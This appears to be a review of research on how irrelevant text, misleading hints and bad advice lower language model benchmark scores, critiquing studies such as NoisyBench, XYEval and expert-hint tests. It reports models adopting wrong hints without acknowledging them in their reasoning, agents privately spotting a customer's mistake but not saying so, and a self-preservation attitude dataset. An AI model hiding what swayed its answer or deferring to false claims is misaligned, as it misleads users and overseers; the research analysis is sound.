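Gupta and colleagues kept ten problems in the prompt and added a small second task to measure its effect. Asking the models to count how often "the" appeared lowered accuracy on the scored problem from 88.3% to 82.2%, and asking them to multiply 34 by 26 lowered it to 85.1%. Asking them to remember three words seemed to have no effect, with an average score of 88.5%. But four of the models lost 1 to 6 points while Llama 3.1 8B gained 14.5, so a tester should look at each model separately.

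The largest loss in arithmetic came from rearranging the text. When Gupta and colleagues mixed the sentences of the ten problems together, labelling each sentence with the problem it belonged to, accuracy fell from 89.5% to 55.1%. Both versions contained the same sentences, so neither the prompt's length nor the amount of irrelevant material can explain the difference. Extra problems seem to do much more harm when the model has to separate them from the scored one.

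Their analogy puzzles show how an added problem can make an item unclear. The model sees pairs of words with codes, works out the rule that turns one code into the other, and applies it to a new pair. The distractors are sets of pairs that follow different rules. In the hardest version, they also involve the same kind of relation between the words, so it is hard to see how a reader could tell which rule to apply. Accuracy in that version was 21.0%, below the 33% expected from guessing among the three rules the prompt allows. Unclear items probably explain at least part of this drop.

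### Documents and old conversations

Systems that search the web or keep a record of earlier chats often give a model text it doesn't need. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) introduces NoisyBench, which tests how such text affects models, using 2,766 questions from eleven datasets. Three datasets require facts from supplied documents, three test reasoning, three test social bias or attitudes such as a wish for self-preservation, and two test whether a model can use software tools to serve customers.

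Each question appears in four versions: clean, with random documents, with random chat history, and with misleading text specific to the question. For the document datasets, the misleading text came with the original benchmark. For the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote passages that resembled the question but did not help answer it. A language model then checked that each passage did not change or reveal the answer, and Lee and colleagues discarded 2.7% of the items.

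The table shows the average score of five of the seven models, all from 2025 and since succeeded.

| Model | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Question-specific text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

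Lee and colleagues report a fall of "up to 80%" in state-of-the-art models. That figure comes from the last row, where a small model with 8 billion parameters falls from 32.4 to 6.3, a relative loss of 80.6%. The relative loss for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 38.3%.

The averages are also harmonic means, so a single very low score can lower them sharply. The ordinary average of 80 and 1 is 40.5, whereas their harmonic mean is about 2. The 8B model's score on one of the customer-service datasets fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Had that one score not changed, the final average would have been about 18.6 instead of 6.3. With ordinary averages, the model's score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 22 points or 45%. That is still a large drop, and it is similar in points to Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop from 80.2 to 57.0.

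Results for individual datasets are more informative. These are Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on five of them.

| Dataset | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Question-specific text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| MuSiQue (facts from several documents) | 87.3 | 85.0 | 84.9 | 37.4 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Survival instinct (attitudes) | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
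| TauBench retail (customer service) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

The effects of distractors varied too much between tasks for a single average to represent them. Misleading text lowered scores sharply where the model had to find facts in documents, but in competition maths it lowered them by only 4.5 points, while random documents lowered them by 6.4. Old chats did the most harm on the survival-instinct questions.

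The BBQ row also contradicts a claim in the paper's text. Lee and colleagues cite the fall from 94.0 to 60.5 as evidence that random text alone can make a model less aligned with the behaviour its developers intended. But in their results, that fall came with question-specific text. Random documents lowered the score by 4 points and random chat by 10. Their other example, DeepSeek-R1's fall on BBQ from 93.0 to 33.7, also came with question-specific text. Random chat did lower Gemini's survival-instinct score by 31 points, which gives the claim some support.

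Distraction may not be the only reason scores fall on BBQ either. Many BBQ questions deliberately leave out the information needed to answer them, and the accepted answer is that nobody can tell. A model could mistake an invented passage on the same theme for the missing evidence.

Different scoring rules make the datasets harder to compare. Most count an item as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which hides occasional errors. The customer-service tasks require every attempt to succeed, so one failed attempt fails the whole item. This stricter rule may explain some of the steep fall in scores on those tasks.

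Lee and colleagues also measured how closely each added text resembled its question. As the resemblance increased, accuracy fell and replies grew longer, but longer distractors did not lead to longer replies. This suggests that models used the extra tokens to assess whether the text was relevant. Models with tools such as a search function and a calculator scored higher than the same models without tools on clean items, but lower on items with added text.

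### Why the remedies differed

Lee and colleagues tried four remedies on three of the models. The next table gives harmonic means with question-specific text.

| Remedy | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| Prompting | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
| Reward for a correct answer | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
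| Reward for a correct answer and for finding the useful text | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The prompts included instructions for finding relevant information in the supplied text, but they helped the two Qwen models only a little. Fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given replies, used replies to questions surrounded by distracting text. It made both Qwen models much worse. Lee and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, meaning that the models lost existing skills while learning to imitate the examples.

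When a model is trained with rewards, it writes its own replies and training reinforces the successful ones. Lee and colleagues think this preserves more of the model's existing ability. But a model can also earn a reward for the final answer by guessing or remembering it. The last remedy adds a second reward when the model copies or paraphrases the useful passage before answering, so training also favours sorting relevant text from irrelevant.

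Fine-tuning failed in Lee and colleagues' study, but in GSM-DC, training on problems with many distractors reduced the drop in scores from 46 points to 4. The same program generated GSM-DC's training and test problems. Lee and colleagues trained on one collection of tasks and tested on another, which is harder and closer to what a developer would need.

Their figures need some caution. The comparison of remedies gives scores only with added text, so it can't show how much of a gain came from resisting distraction and how much from getting better at the tasks overall. The largest gain reported for Qwen3-4B, to an average of 55.5 with random documents, appears to be an error, because the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of about 45. With the same kind of misleading text and no remedy, Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 28.0 on one document dataset in the main results but 61.0 in the comparison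 of remedies. That difference is larger than any remedy's effect on the model's average.

### Separating length from content

A longer context often contains more misleading text, so a tester has to vary length and misleading text separately. *The First Drop of Ink* keeps the length fixed and changes the content. Each prompt contains one passage with the answer to a question. The rest is repeated filler about green grass and blue sky, random Wikipedia passages, or misleading passages that share the question's topic but lack the answer.

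The table shows percentage accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, for contexts of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Each condition has 200 questions, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

| Model | 4,000, filler | 128,000, filler | 128,000, random passages | 128,000, 10% misleading and 90% filler | 128,000, all misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 76.0 | 55.5 | 30.5 | 29.0 | 23.0 |
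| Qwen2.5 7B | 84.5 | 68.0 | 44.5 | 45.5 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0 | 87.0 | 82.5 | 72.5 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 93.0 | 91.5 | 91.5 | 84.5 | 77.5 |

Length alone lowered the scores of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-Next 80B by at most 2 points, so nearly all their loss came from the content. It lowered the other two models' scores by 16 to 21 points. The same 128,000-token document could therefore test how one model handles length and how another handles misleading text, and a tester who skips the filler condition would not know which of the two was being tested.

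For Llama 3.1 8B, the first 10% of misleading text caused 14.5 of the 25 points lost. The researchers explain the steep start through attention, the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next one. If a fraction p of the surrounding text is misleading, their formula for the attention on the passage with the answer is

attention = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the attention the surrounding text would draw if it were all filler, and b is the attention it would draw if it were all misleading, both relative to the passage with the answer. The term c covers the rest of the prompt. When b is much larger than a, even a small p makes the denominator large, so adding more misleading text makes less difference. Measurements inside Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a misleading token draws about 340 times as much attention as a filler token. If 10% of the surrounding text were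 misleading, that 10% would then draw about 97% of the attention going to the surrounding passages. But accuracy need not follow attention closely, since the first 1% of misleading text lowered this model's score by only 1.5 points.

The steep initial drop depends on a long context. At 4,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B scored 89.0% with filler, 89.5% with 10% misleading text and 82.5% with only misleading text around the answer.

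The researchers also removed passages to shorten the context from 131,000 to 47,000 tokens. Accuracy rose by about the same amount whether the passages were misleading or random, so they attribute the gain to the shorter length. That explanation is doubtful for Llama 3.1 8B, because 128,000 tokens with only filler barely hurt its performance. The removed passages were real prose that could compete with the one containing the answer, and reduced competition may better explain the gain.

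Gupta and colleagues found large losses in newer models when they added real documents, but they did not control for length. Averaged across GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models, F1 on questions about legal contracts fell from 74.4 to 47.5 when the prompt grew from one excerpt to fifty. On questions about scientific papers, it fell from 45.7 to 23.7 when the prompt held seven papers instead of one. Adjusting the Qwen3 models' internal activations to counter these effects recovered only 0.42 points on average across their tests.

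Adding a lot of irrelevant text can also leave scores almost unchanged. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* tested whether sixteen open-weight models could follow a chain of four rules, such as "if A then B", among up to 128 unrelated ones. Nine never scored below 95%. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 90% with 32 unrelated rules, and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% with 64. The scores exclude replies that were cut off, so the output limit doesn't explain these drops. However, each condition had only 20 puzzles, so a score of 90% means two errors.

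These distractors were easy to reject because the unrelated rules were meant to share no names with the chain. A model could follow the names and skip everything else, which it could not do with a misleading Wikipedia passage about the right person. The accepted answer to all of these puzzles was also "True", so a model biased towards that answer would score well however many unrelated rules were added. Some of the models may have had this bias. In a separate test, where one statement contradicted the chain and the accepted answer was "Indeterminate", the seven models not trained for long reasoning almost never gave that answer and usually answered "True".

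## Injecting hints and bad advice

Hints name an answer or suggest a method, whereas irrelevant sentences and documents can mislead a model without doing either. Both kinds of hint can be correct or misleading, as in these additions to the Mara item, whose answer is 18.

| | Correct | Misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Names an answer | Her teacher says that the answer is 18. | Her teacher says that the answer is 23. |
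| Suggests a method | I think you should subtract the apples she gives away. | I think you only need to add up what she picks. |

A hint's effect is easier to trace when it names an answer than when it suggests a method. If the hint says a teacher got 23 and the model also answers 23, the model probably followed the hint. A model given a method may follow it but make a mistake in another step, or start with it and then abandon it. Suggested methods are closer to ordinary use, though, because people who ask for help often have an idea of how to solve the problem but seldom know the answer.

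A test with misleading hints needs two controls, filler and correct hints. The most useful count with filler is how often the model switches from the right answer to the option the misleading hint names, since this estimates how often that switch happens by chance. Correct hints show whether the model uses hints and how well it tells good ones from bad. A model that ignores the misleading hint of 23 may have checked the sum, or it may ignore all hints. If it follows correct hints on problems it would otherwise get wrong, it is probably checking. A model that follows correct and misleading hints equally often is probably copying them.

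The effect of a correct hint also depends on its strength. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) showed models part of a worked solution and found that accuracy rose smoothly as they revealed more of it. When they hid random words, accuracy rose steadily with the share left visible. When they revealed the solution from the beginning, accuracy barely changed until most of it was visible. A tester who tries a single weak hint about method could wrongly conclude that the model ignores hints.

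### A wrong answer from a claimed expert

*When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tests how naming an answer affects models' responses to 5,000 multiple-choice questions, 1,000 each in English, Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu. The English questions come from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard questions on many subjects, and the others from a similar set in Indian languages. In May 2026, Ravikiran and Vohra gave each question to four models under 11 conditions, producing 220,000 answers.

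Ravikiran and Vohra tested each item under eleven conditions. One was the clean item, and another added the filler "This question was selected from an evaluation set." Four misleading hints attributed a wrong option to most people who saw the question, a subject expert, another AI assistant or a student. Three more attributed it to a source that is correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. In the last two conditions, the hints attributed the right option to the majority or the expert. For each item, the researchers picked one wrong option at random and used it in all seven misleading hints, so no source could seem more persuasive just because its wrong option was more tempting.

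Their main measure is the switch rate, which they call NC-MCAR, for neutral-conditioned misleading cue adoption rate:

switch rate = (items answered correctly without a hint and with the hinted wrong option after it) / (items answered correctly without a hint and with any valid option after it)

After the four hints that named a kind of source, GPT-5.4 chose the hinted option 21.4% of the time, but that figure includes many items it would have got wrong without the hint. Its switch rate, which leaves those items out, was 10.1%.

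The table gives the switch rate in per cent for each misleading hint.

| Model | Expert | Majority | Other AI | Student | 20% reliable | 50% reliable | 90% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.0 | 12.9 | 1.3 | 5.4 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0 | 9.1 | 11.1 | 14.5 | 1.3 | 8.8 | 58.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.0 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.4 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.0 | 20.4 | 18.1 | 34.7 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 25.9 |

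Across the four models, the switch rate was 41.1% when the prompt credited an answer to an expert and 12.5% when it credited one to the majority. In one item, GPT-5.4 correctly translated "Leo is taller than Cathy" into logical notation. It kept its answer when the prompt credited the reversed version to another AI assistant but gave it up when the prompt credited that version to an expert. The ranking of the weaker sources means less, partly because the student "guessed" an option in the English prompts while the others "chose" one.

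Stated reliability affected the models differently. Gemma's switch rate rose from 1.3% to 58.6% as stated reliability went from 20% to 90%, and Claude's rose mainly at 90%. GPT-5.4 hardly responded to the figure, and Qwen followed a source that was usually wrong as readily as one that was usually right.

The filler left accuracy at 49.9%, while the misleading expert hint cut it to 30.0%, so an extra sentence alone can't explain the expert's effect. Correct hints raised accuracy to 73.8% when attributed to the majority and 84.9% when attributed to the expert. These figures suggest that the models did more than copy the hints. If they kept nearly all their right answers, the correct expert hint must have fixed about 70% of the items they would otherwise have missed, and the correct majority hint about 48%, both well above the matching switch rates. The difference may arise because right answers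 are usually more plausible than wrong options picked at random, but only if the models weighed the hint against the question.

Ravikiran and Vohra had the data to calculate the noise floor but did not report it, so readers can't distinguish small rates, such as Claude's 1.3% for hints attributed to another AI, from chance. The floor is probably low for Claude and Gemma, since at least one type of hint changed each model's answers only 1.3% of the time. Qwen's lowest rate was 18.1%, so its floor could be much higher.

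The published confidence intervals also look too wide. Claude got about 2,400 of the 5,000 items right without a hint, so the interval around its 37.0% should extend only about 2 points either way. The published interval runs from 31.1% to 43.3%, which fits about 240 items, and the other models' intervals are too wide by a similar factor. Either the intervals are wrong or the results come from about 500 items instead of 5,000. In both cases, the gap between the expert and the majority is too large to be due to chance.

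These rates are also for quick answers, because Ravikiran and Vohra asked for a single letter and turned off extended reasoning where they could. They excluded replies without a usable letter, which made up 11.0% of Claude's replies to the hints that named a kind of source. Longer reasoning may not remove the effect. *Who Endorsed It?* (2026) compared endorsements from people of rising seniority, for example from medical students up to board-certified physicians. Endorsements from more senior people influenced the answers more, and reasoning models were about as susceptible as the others.

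### Why some hints do little and others a lot

Chen and Liu (2026), in *SemVerBench*, found almost no harm from misleading hints. Their items ask whether a version of a software package satisfies a rule, such as whether version 1.0.5 counts as ">1". In Cargo, the package manager for the Rust language, it doesn't, because ">1" means 2.0.0 or later. They took the 61 of 240 items that models most often got wrong and added a weak hint ("I think the answer is...") that was correct, neutral or false. The table shows percentage accuracy in June 2026.

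| Model | No hint | False | Neutral | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80 | 80 | 75 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67 | 74 | 72 | 97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57 | 62 | 57 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 51 | 57 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 56 | 54 | 52 |
| GPT-5.1 | 39 | 57 | 49 | 56 |

The false hint did not lower any model's score. Chen and Liu's conclusion that models adopt correct hints and resist weak false ones fits only the Claude models well. The three OpenAI models did at least as well with a false hint as with a correct one, so the hint's content seems not to have affected their scores. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, even a neutral hint raised accuracy by 10 points. Chen and Liu suggest that the presence of a hint may prompt weaker models to check their work. The gain could also be chance, because each condition was a single run of 61 items.

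The choice of hard items also limited how far a false hint could lower the score. Every question has only two possible answers, so on an item the model would get wrong anyway, the false hint gives the same wrong answer. GPT-5.1 got only about 24 of the 61 items right without a hint, so a false hint could lower its score only on those.

Misleading hints had a far larger effect on medical questions. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" to 100 questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam. All three models they tested now have successors.

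| Model | No hint (%) | Correct hint (%) | Misleading hint (%) | Drop with misleading hint (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91 | 100 | 26 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 100 | 20 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 99 | 13 | 74 |

Afolabi and colleagues don't give a switch rate in the sense used here, but their totals imply rates of at least 71% for ChatGPT-5, 78% for Claude and 83% for Gemini. They had no filler condition for this test, but chance is unlikely to explain much of drops this large. The models didn't follow every cue, though. When the worked examples in the prompt always had B as the right answer, the models chose a wrong B in only 1% to 2% of cases.

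The wording probably explains much of the contrast with SemVerBench. "I think the answer is..." is an opinion that the model can check against a rule. "Hint: the correct answer is B" is stated as fact, without a source, and appears among the tester's instructions, just before the required output format. People who write exam questions normally know the answers, so a model could treat the hint as part of the task. The medical result may therefore measure how much models rely on what the prompt's writer tells them.

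Hints can also lower scores by more than the headline figures show. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of hints on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both now outdated, using problems without answer options. When AIME problems came with a wrong answer that a professor supposedly vouched for, Gemini's accuracy fell from 68.5% to 62.9%. But these percentages cover only replies in the required format, which fell from 73 to 35 out of 100. Out of all 100 problems, Gemini's correct answers in that format fell from 50 to 22, a drop of 28 points instead of about 6.

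Some of the wrong answers that Marioriyad and colleagues used were also easy to reject. They multiplied the right answer by a random factor between 0.1 and 10, then added a number between −100 and 100. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, but this can produce numbers outside that range. A model could dismiss those without solving the problem, so the test may understate the effect of a plausible wrong answer.

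### How often models mention the hint

When a model's explanation discloses that it followed a hint, the user can object. In the medical study, ChatGPT-5's and Gemini's explanations never acknowledged the hint, whether it was correct or misleading. Claude's explanations acknowledged 51 of the 100 misleading hints and none of the correct ones, but Claude chose the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not they did. Afolabi and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences of explanation and searched them for set phrases, so they may have missed subtler mentions.

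*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint. In 10,276 cases, a model changed its answer to the hinted option. The model's written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of these cases for Seed-1.6-Flash and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with the other models in between.

How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the source it gave for the answer. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints that attributed the answer to the model itself in an earlier conversation, 53.9% of those that cited a Stanford professor, and 79.4% of those that cited unauthorised access to the answer key.

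Some of the unacknowledged changes may have had nothing to do with the hint. Young ran each question once without a hint and had no filler condition, so an answer that moved to the hinted option by chance counts as influenced by the hint. The hint about an earlier conversation changed only about 11% of answers, compared with 54% for the stolen answer key. Chance moves could therefore make up a larger share of the changes attributed to the earlier-conversation hint and lower its acknowledgement rate.

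The rates also depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Young's main figures come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint. A second method searched for telltale words and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The overall rate was 82.6% with this method and 69.7% with Sonnet. For the professor hint, the rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and still present its answer as independently reasoned, so counting such mentions as acknowledgements makes models look much more open about using the hint.

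Testers who see only the final answer will miss most acknowledgements of the hint. A keyword search found them in the working about 87.5% of the time, but in the final answer only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. However, a final answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short, so a model may leave out the hint because it leaves out most of its working.

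The form of the hint can also change how often a model mentions it. In the experiments by Marioriyad and colleagues, a correct answer attributed to a professor raised Gemini's accuracy on AIME problems from 68.5% to 94.4%, and Gemini never mentioned the hint. When the professor instead gave an equation that evaluates to the answer, Gemini mentioned it 78.1% of the time. A model has to work out the equation to use it, which puts the equation into the written reasoning, so the higher rate need not mean that the model was more candid.

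A low acknowledgement rate is most worrying where hints do the most harm. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) compared fabricated evidence with bare assertions and found that models were least likely to disclose the kind of misleading text that swayed them most.

### Bad advice for agents

People who give a task to an AI agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, often suggest how to do it. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the suggestion is wrong. It is named after the "XY problem", in which someone asks for help with an attempted solution, X, instead of the real problem, Y.

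On most of the benchmarks, a language model writes the bad advice. It first reads the task and the correct solution or answer, and for software tasks it also reads the tests and explores the files. It then writes a suggestion that should make the agent fail if followed. The suggestion starts with "I think" and must sound confident. In one task from the web framework Django, the fault is in the validators that check usernames, but the suggestion places it in the form that collects them and describes the validators as working as designed.

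XYEval adds the suggestion to the original task and leaves the files, tests and scoring unchanged. An agent can therefore still succeed by ignoring it. Wu and colleagues report the change relative to the clean score:

relative change = (score with advice − clean score) / clean score

The next table gives this change in per cent for five models, all since succeeded.

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
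|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | −11.2 | −22.7 | −25.9 | −37.2 | −26.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | −16.1 | −20.5 | −10.9 | −9.2 | −10.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (longer software tasks) | −16.2 | −16.5 | −30.8 | −20.3 | +2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | −9.1 | −24.2 | −46.7 | −34.4 | −20.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | −8.7 | −15.9 | −11.2 | −11.6 | −6.3 |
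| MCP-Atlas (research with tools) | −6.0 | −20.6 | −26.2 | −18.0 | −17.8 |

The largest relative fall was 46.7%, with Gemini 3.1 Pro dropping 31 points on Terminal-Bench, from 67.4% to 36.0%. The only rise, 2.4%, amounts to three more tasks solved out of 200 and could easily be chance. Chance also inflates the figures that Wu and colleagues give for previously solved tasks alone, because an agent can fail some of those on a second attempt without any advice.

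Comparisons between models need care because the models didn't all get the same advice. On Terminal-Bench, each Gemini model wrote its own advice, while Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the advice for Claude and GPT-5.5. Part of the reason Claude's score fell only slightly could be that Gemini's advice was less likely to mislead it than its own would have been.

### Checking that the advice caused the drop

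In SWE-bench Verified, 298 of the 500 software reports already included the reporter's own diagnosis or proposed fix, so adding a false suggestion could give an agent conflicting advice. Wu and colleagues used a language model to separate each report into a factual description and any advice, then replaced the original advice with misleading advice. They also recombined the description with the original advice to see whether rewriting alone changed the score.

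| Version of the report | Gemini 3.1 Pro (%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.2 | 78.0 |
| Original with misleading advice added | 68.8 | 72.4 |
| Rewritten, with its original advice | 76.6 | 77.2 |
| Rewritten, with misleading advice instead | 68.8 | 70.8 |

Rewriting alone lowered the score by less than a point. Replacing the original advice might have lowered the score by removing useful information, but adding bad advice to the full report lowered it nearly as much. Neither the missing information nor the conflict between the original and bad advice can explain much of the drop.

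XYEval has no correct or neutral suggestions to compare with the misleading ones. A partial substitute is a test in which Wu and colleagues added a system instruction (one that applies throughout the task) quoting the bad advice and telling the agent to ignore it. On the three agent benchmarks where they tried this, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash came within 3.3% of their clean scores or slightly above them. The advice was still present, so most of the drop must have come from acting on it. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same instruction raised both models' scores 12% to 14% above the clean ones. The advice had been written by a model that knew the right answer, so labelling it as wrong gave away part of the solution.

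Bad advice doesn't always lead to failure. When Wu and colleagues ordered agents to follow it exactly, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 60.6%. Wu and colleagues credit this to agents running tests and correcting themselves. Some of the suggestions may also have been harmless, since the prompt for writing them asked for a best attempt if no suggestion would make the tests fail. In either case, the drop in scores understates how often agents accept the advice.

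### Customers who insist

In the customer-service benchmark, a language model plays the customer and suggests bad ideas written by human experts, such as upgrading to business class or cancelling an order. The customer has to accept the agent's judgement if the agent objects, but confirms the mistaken action if the agent agrees. Some of the largest losses occurred on this benchmark. Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on airline tasks fell from 90% to 42%, a relative loss of 53.3%.

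Wu and colleagues also tried a more demanding customer, who gives in only after a full explanation. They report that performance falls further, but the evidence for this is weak. Across three Gemini models and three kinds of business, the relative score changed by anywhere from a further loss of 4.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.2. The largest change amounts to about five of 114 tasks. Telling the agent to expect insistence and explain itself had a much larger effect, reducing Gemini 3.7 Flash's loss on retail tasks from 26.0% to 4.0%.

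In some conversations, following the customer looks reasonable. One retail customer asks to change some T-shirts to purple, then says, "Let's just cancel the order instead," and confirms when the agent describes the refund. The agent cancels the order and fails the task, because the benchmark still expects the colour change. Many human assistants would also cancel, since customers have the right to change their request, so this insertion arguably changes the correct answer.

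### What the agents did, and what a warning changed

Wu and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and mark where agents disagreed with the advice or complied with it. Disagreement was common in successful runs, while compliance appeared mostly in failed ones and usually began early. Agents took about as many turns with the advice as without it. In most cases of compliance, including 53.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 89.3% of GPT-5.5's, agents accepted the advice as fact without assessing it. Because the judging model read whole transcripts, signs of failure may have influenced what it marked as compliance.

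In the customer-service transcripts, the agents recognised the flaw or the relevant policy in their private reasoning in 92.1% of conversations on average. But in 23.0% to 33.8% of those conversations, depending on the Gemini model, they never told the customer. In these cases the agents failed the task even though they were able to find the mistake.

Adding a general warning about the XY problem to the system instruction helped more in some cases than in others. The table shows the relative change in score, first without the warning and then with it.

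| Benchmark | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | −25.9 to −15.0 | −37.2 to −20.1 | −26.5 to −7.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −10.9 to −11.1 | −9.2 to −6.7 | Unclear |
| Terminal-Bench | −46.7 to −18.3 | −34.4 to −16.4 | −20.0 to +1.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | −11.2 to +4.3 | −11.6 to −2.6 | −6.3 to +0.1 |

One entry is unclear because Wu and colleagues report a score for Gemini 3.7 Flash with the warning on SWE-bench Verified but also say they did not run that test. The clean scores come from runs without the warning, so if telling a model to think critically also improves its work on clean tasks, part of the recovery does not come from resisting bad advice.

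### When following a hint is reasonable

A subject expert is more likely than most people to be right, so a claim about what an expert chose is evidence. How much it should count depends on the source's reliability and on the model's confidence in its own answer. Suppose that a question has k options and a source is right with probability r, with its errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the hinted option is right, as against the model's own choice:

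odds after the hint = odds before the hint × r(k − 1) / (1 − r)

On a question with ten options, a hint from a source that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of the hinted answer against the model's own by 81. The factor is 9 for a source that is right half the time and 2.25 for one that is right 20% of the time, which is still better than guessing. A model that considers its own answer 20 times as likely as the hinted one should therefore switch only for the 90% source.

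By this standard, a low switch rate isn't always good. Gemma's rates of 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% at least rise with the source's stated reliability. GPT-5.4 switched least often for the 90% source, yet it got only 46% of the clean items right, so a source that good would be a better guide than its own quick answers. It may have discounted the stated figure or ignored useful evidence. Qwen's nearly equal rates for all three sources are hard to justify, whatever one assumes about the sources' reliability.

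Models should also defer more when they are unsure, and the models that Ravikiran and Vohra tested did. The switch rate was 6.6% on English items that all three other models got right and 27.8% on those that none of them did. Some of the answers to those harder items were probably lucky guesses, so a model loses little by abandoning them.

A cleaner test uses sources that deserve no trust. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, so the formula multiplies the odds by 1. A source that is never right should make the hinted option less likely. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) described such sources to a Gemma and a Qwen model on sets of 200 question pairs. Both models moved substantially towards the hinted answer at 25% and even at 0%. They also moved further for a source that was right 1% of the time than for one that was right 5% of the time,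 which no sensible weighing of the evidence would produce.

Outside such tests, it is hard to calculate how much a model should defer to a source. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to judge changes of answer, but notes that real conversations rarely reveal how informative a source is or how confident the model was. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the same source could help a model on questions it was bad at and harm it on questions it was good at. When the source was right 80% of the time and otherwise gave near misses, always consulting it left accuracy at most 9.5 points below the best possible policy, while never consulting it left accuracy 18 to 35 points below.

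Testing for sycophancy, meaning undue agreement with the user, requires another control. *BASIL* (2025) treats a user's stated belief as evidence and compares its effect with the effect of the same belief held by a third party. If the user is no better informed than the third party, any extra shift towards the user's view is deference rather than a response to evidence.

A drop in score is therefore a more serious failure when the model could have checked the advice. A model that can subtract 5 from 23 has little reason to accept the teacher's answer to the Mara item, and a coding agent can run the tests before it trusts a diagnosis. A model that must answer a difficult medical question with a single letter has less basis for rejecting an expert's answer. In all three cases, switching answers doesn't by itself show that the model couldn't solve the item.

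Most of these tests also make deference look worse than it would be in practice, because the "expert" in a misleading condition is always wrong. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) calls for tests in which sources have a stable reliability that a model can learn. If a source described as 90% correct were right on 90% of the items, a model that trusted it sensibly would usually score higher, and a drop in accuracy would be much better evidence of misplaced trust.

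## Checking that the right answer has not changed

The published examples from the best-known experiment with irrelevant facts resemble the sentence about Mara's bruised apples. Researchers still disagree about whether the models reasoned badly or the problems were unclear.

### GSM-NoOp

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 problems. For another set, GSM-NoOp, they added statements that seem relevant but do not affect the answer.

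In the main example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The question is how many kiwis he has. The accepted answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

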